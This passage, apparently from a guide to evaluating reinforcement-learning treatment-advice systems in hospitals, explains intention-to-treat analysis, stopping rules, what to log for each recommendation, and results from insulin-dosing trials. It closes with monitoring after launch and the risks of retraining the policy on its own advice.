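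The main analysis should keep every patient in their randomly assigned group, whether or not doctors followed the system's advice. This is called *intention to treat*. Doctors are likely to override the system in the patients who worry them most, so leaving those patients out would make the system look safer than it is. An analysis based on whether doctors followed the advice can help explain the main result, but it is a matched-care comparison with the same weaknesses as the one in OVISS.

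An independent committee should be able to stop the trial under rules set before the first patient enters. If the committee tested the difference in deaths five times at the usual 5 percent threshold, the risk of a false alarm would rise to about 14 percent, so each test needs a stricter threshold. A committee that tracked only deaths would also notice harm late. With 250 patients in each group and a death rate near 21 percent, the difference would have to reach about seven percentage points to be significant even at the usual threshold. The rules should therefore also cover single events, such as serious harm after staff followed a hazardous recommendation, or a software fault that shows one patient's advice for another.

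For each recommendation, the trial should log the software version and everything recorded in silent running, along with:

- the dose the doctor intended before seeing the advice
- whether and when the doctor opened the advice, and how long the decision took
- the dose ordered and the dose actually delivered
- any override, its reason, and any request for senior help
- later blood pressures, complications and survival

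### What completed trials have found

The best example of a learned policy moving through these stages comes from type 2 diabetes. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an insulin-dosing policy on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. They first compared its doses with those of an expert panel for 40 past patients. The policy's average error was 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. Specialists then judged its advice at the bedside of 20 current patients.

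In the final step, 16 patients received insulin guided by the policy for five days. Doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

This was a feasibility trial with no control group. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so their glucose would probably have fallen under a competent doctor's care too. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 percent.

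Several of the same researchers later ran a randomised trial of an insulin-dosing system, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to either the system or senior specialists for five days. Doctors checked the system's advice each morning and adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. The article calls the system machine learning and doesn't call it reinforcement learning, but the system is a learned policy that recommends doses.

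Patients in the system's group spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6 percent in the specialists' group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the system as *non-inferior*, meaning not unacceptably worse, if the whole interval was above −6. The result met that criterion, but it didn't show that the system was better. Six percentage points is about 86 minutes a day, and a reader should ask a diabetes specialist whether losing that much time in range would be acceptable.

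The researchers planned for only 142 patients in the insulin trial because time in range is a continuous measure, available for almost everyone within days. A sepsis trial has to wait for deaths and detect a small difference in death rates. Sepsis advice may also be followed less often. Nearly 99 percent of the insulin system's advice was adopted, so the trial came close to testing the policy itself, whereas clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study agreed with sepsis advice less than half the time.

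*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, an October 2026 review of randomised trials, warns that such systems range from dose advice to automated insulin pumps, so success with one is weak evidence for another. There is little trial evidence outside diabetes. Syfrah's *reinforcement learning* lists four trials registered under that term. Three are complete, on diabetes, health messaging and reducing unneeded medicines, and investigators withdrew the fourth, on dosing the anticoagulant warfarin. The list omits Wang and colleagues' registered trial, so an auditor should also search by drug and disease.

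### After launch

A successful trial provides evidence about one version of the software in one period. The Evidence Ladder recommends that hospitals then track the mix of recommended treatments, outcomes in subgroups, overrides and data quality. A substantial change should lead to a review, a return to the earlier system or a new prospective test. The override rate could rise because the patients or a guideline changed, or because staff lost confidence after one bad recommendation. The logged reasons for overrides help distinguish these causes.

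A hospital loses its comparison group once every unit uses the system. It can keep one for longer by introducing the system unit by unit in random order. Once doctors follow most of the advice, new records will contain few examples of other treatments, so more actions will lack supporting data in the next audit. If developers retrain the policy on those records, it will learn partly from its own advice. The doses that doctors intended before they saw the advice are then the best remaining evidence of how they would have treated these patients without it.
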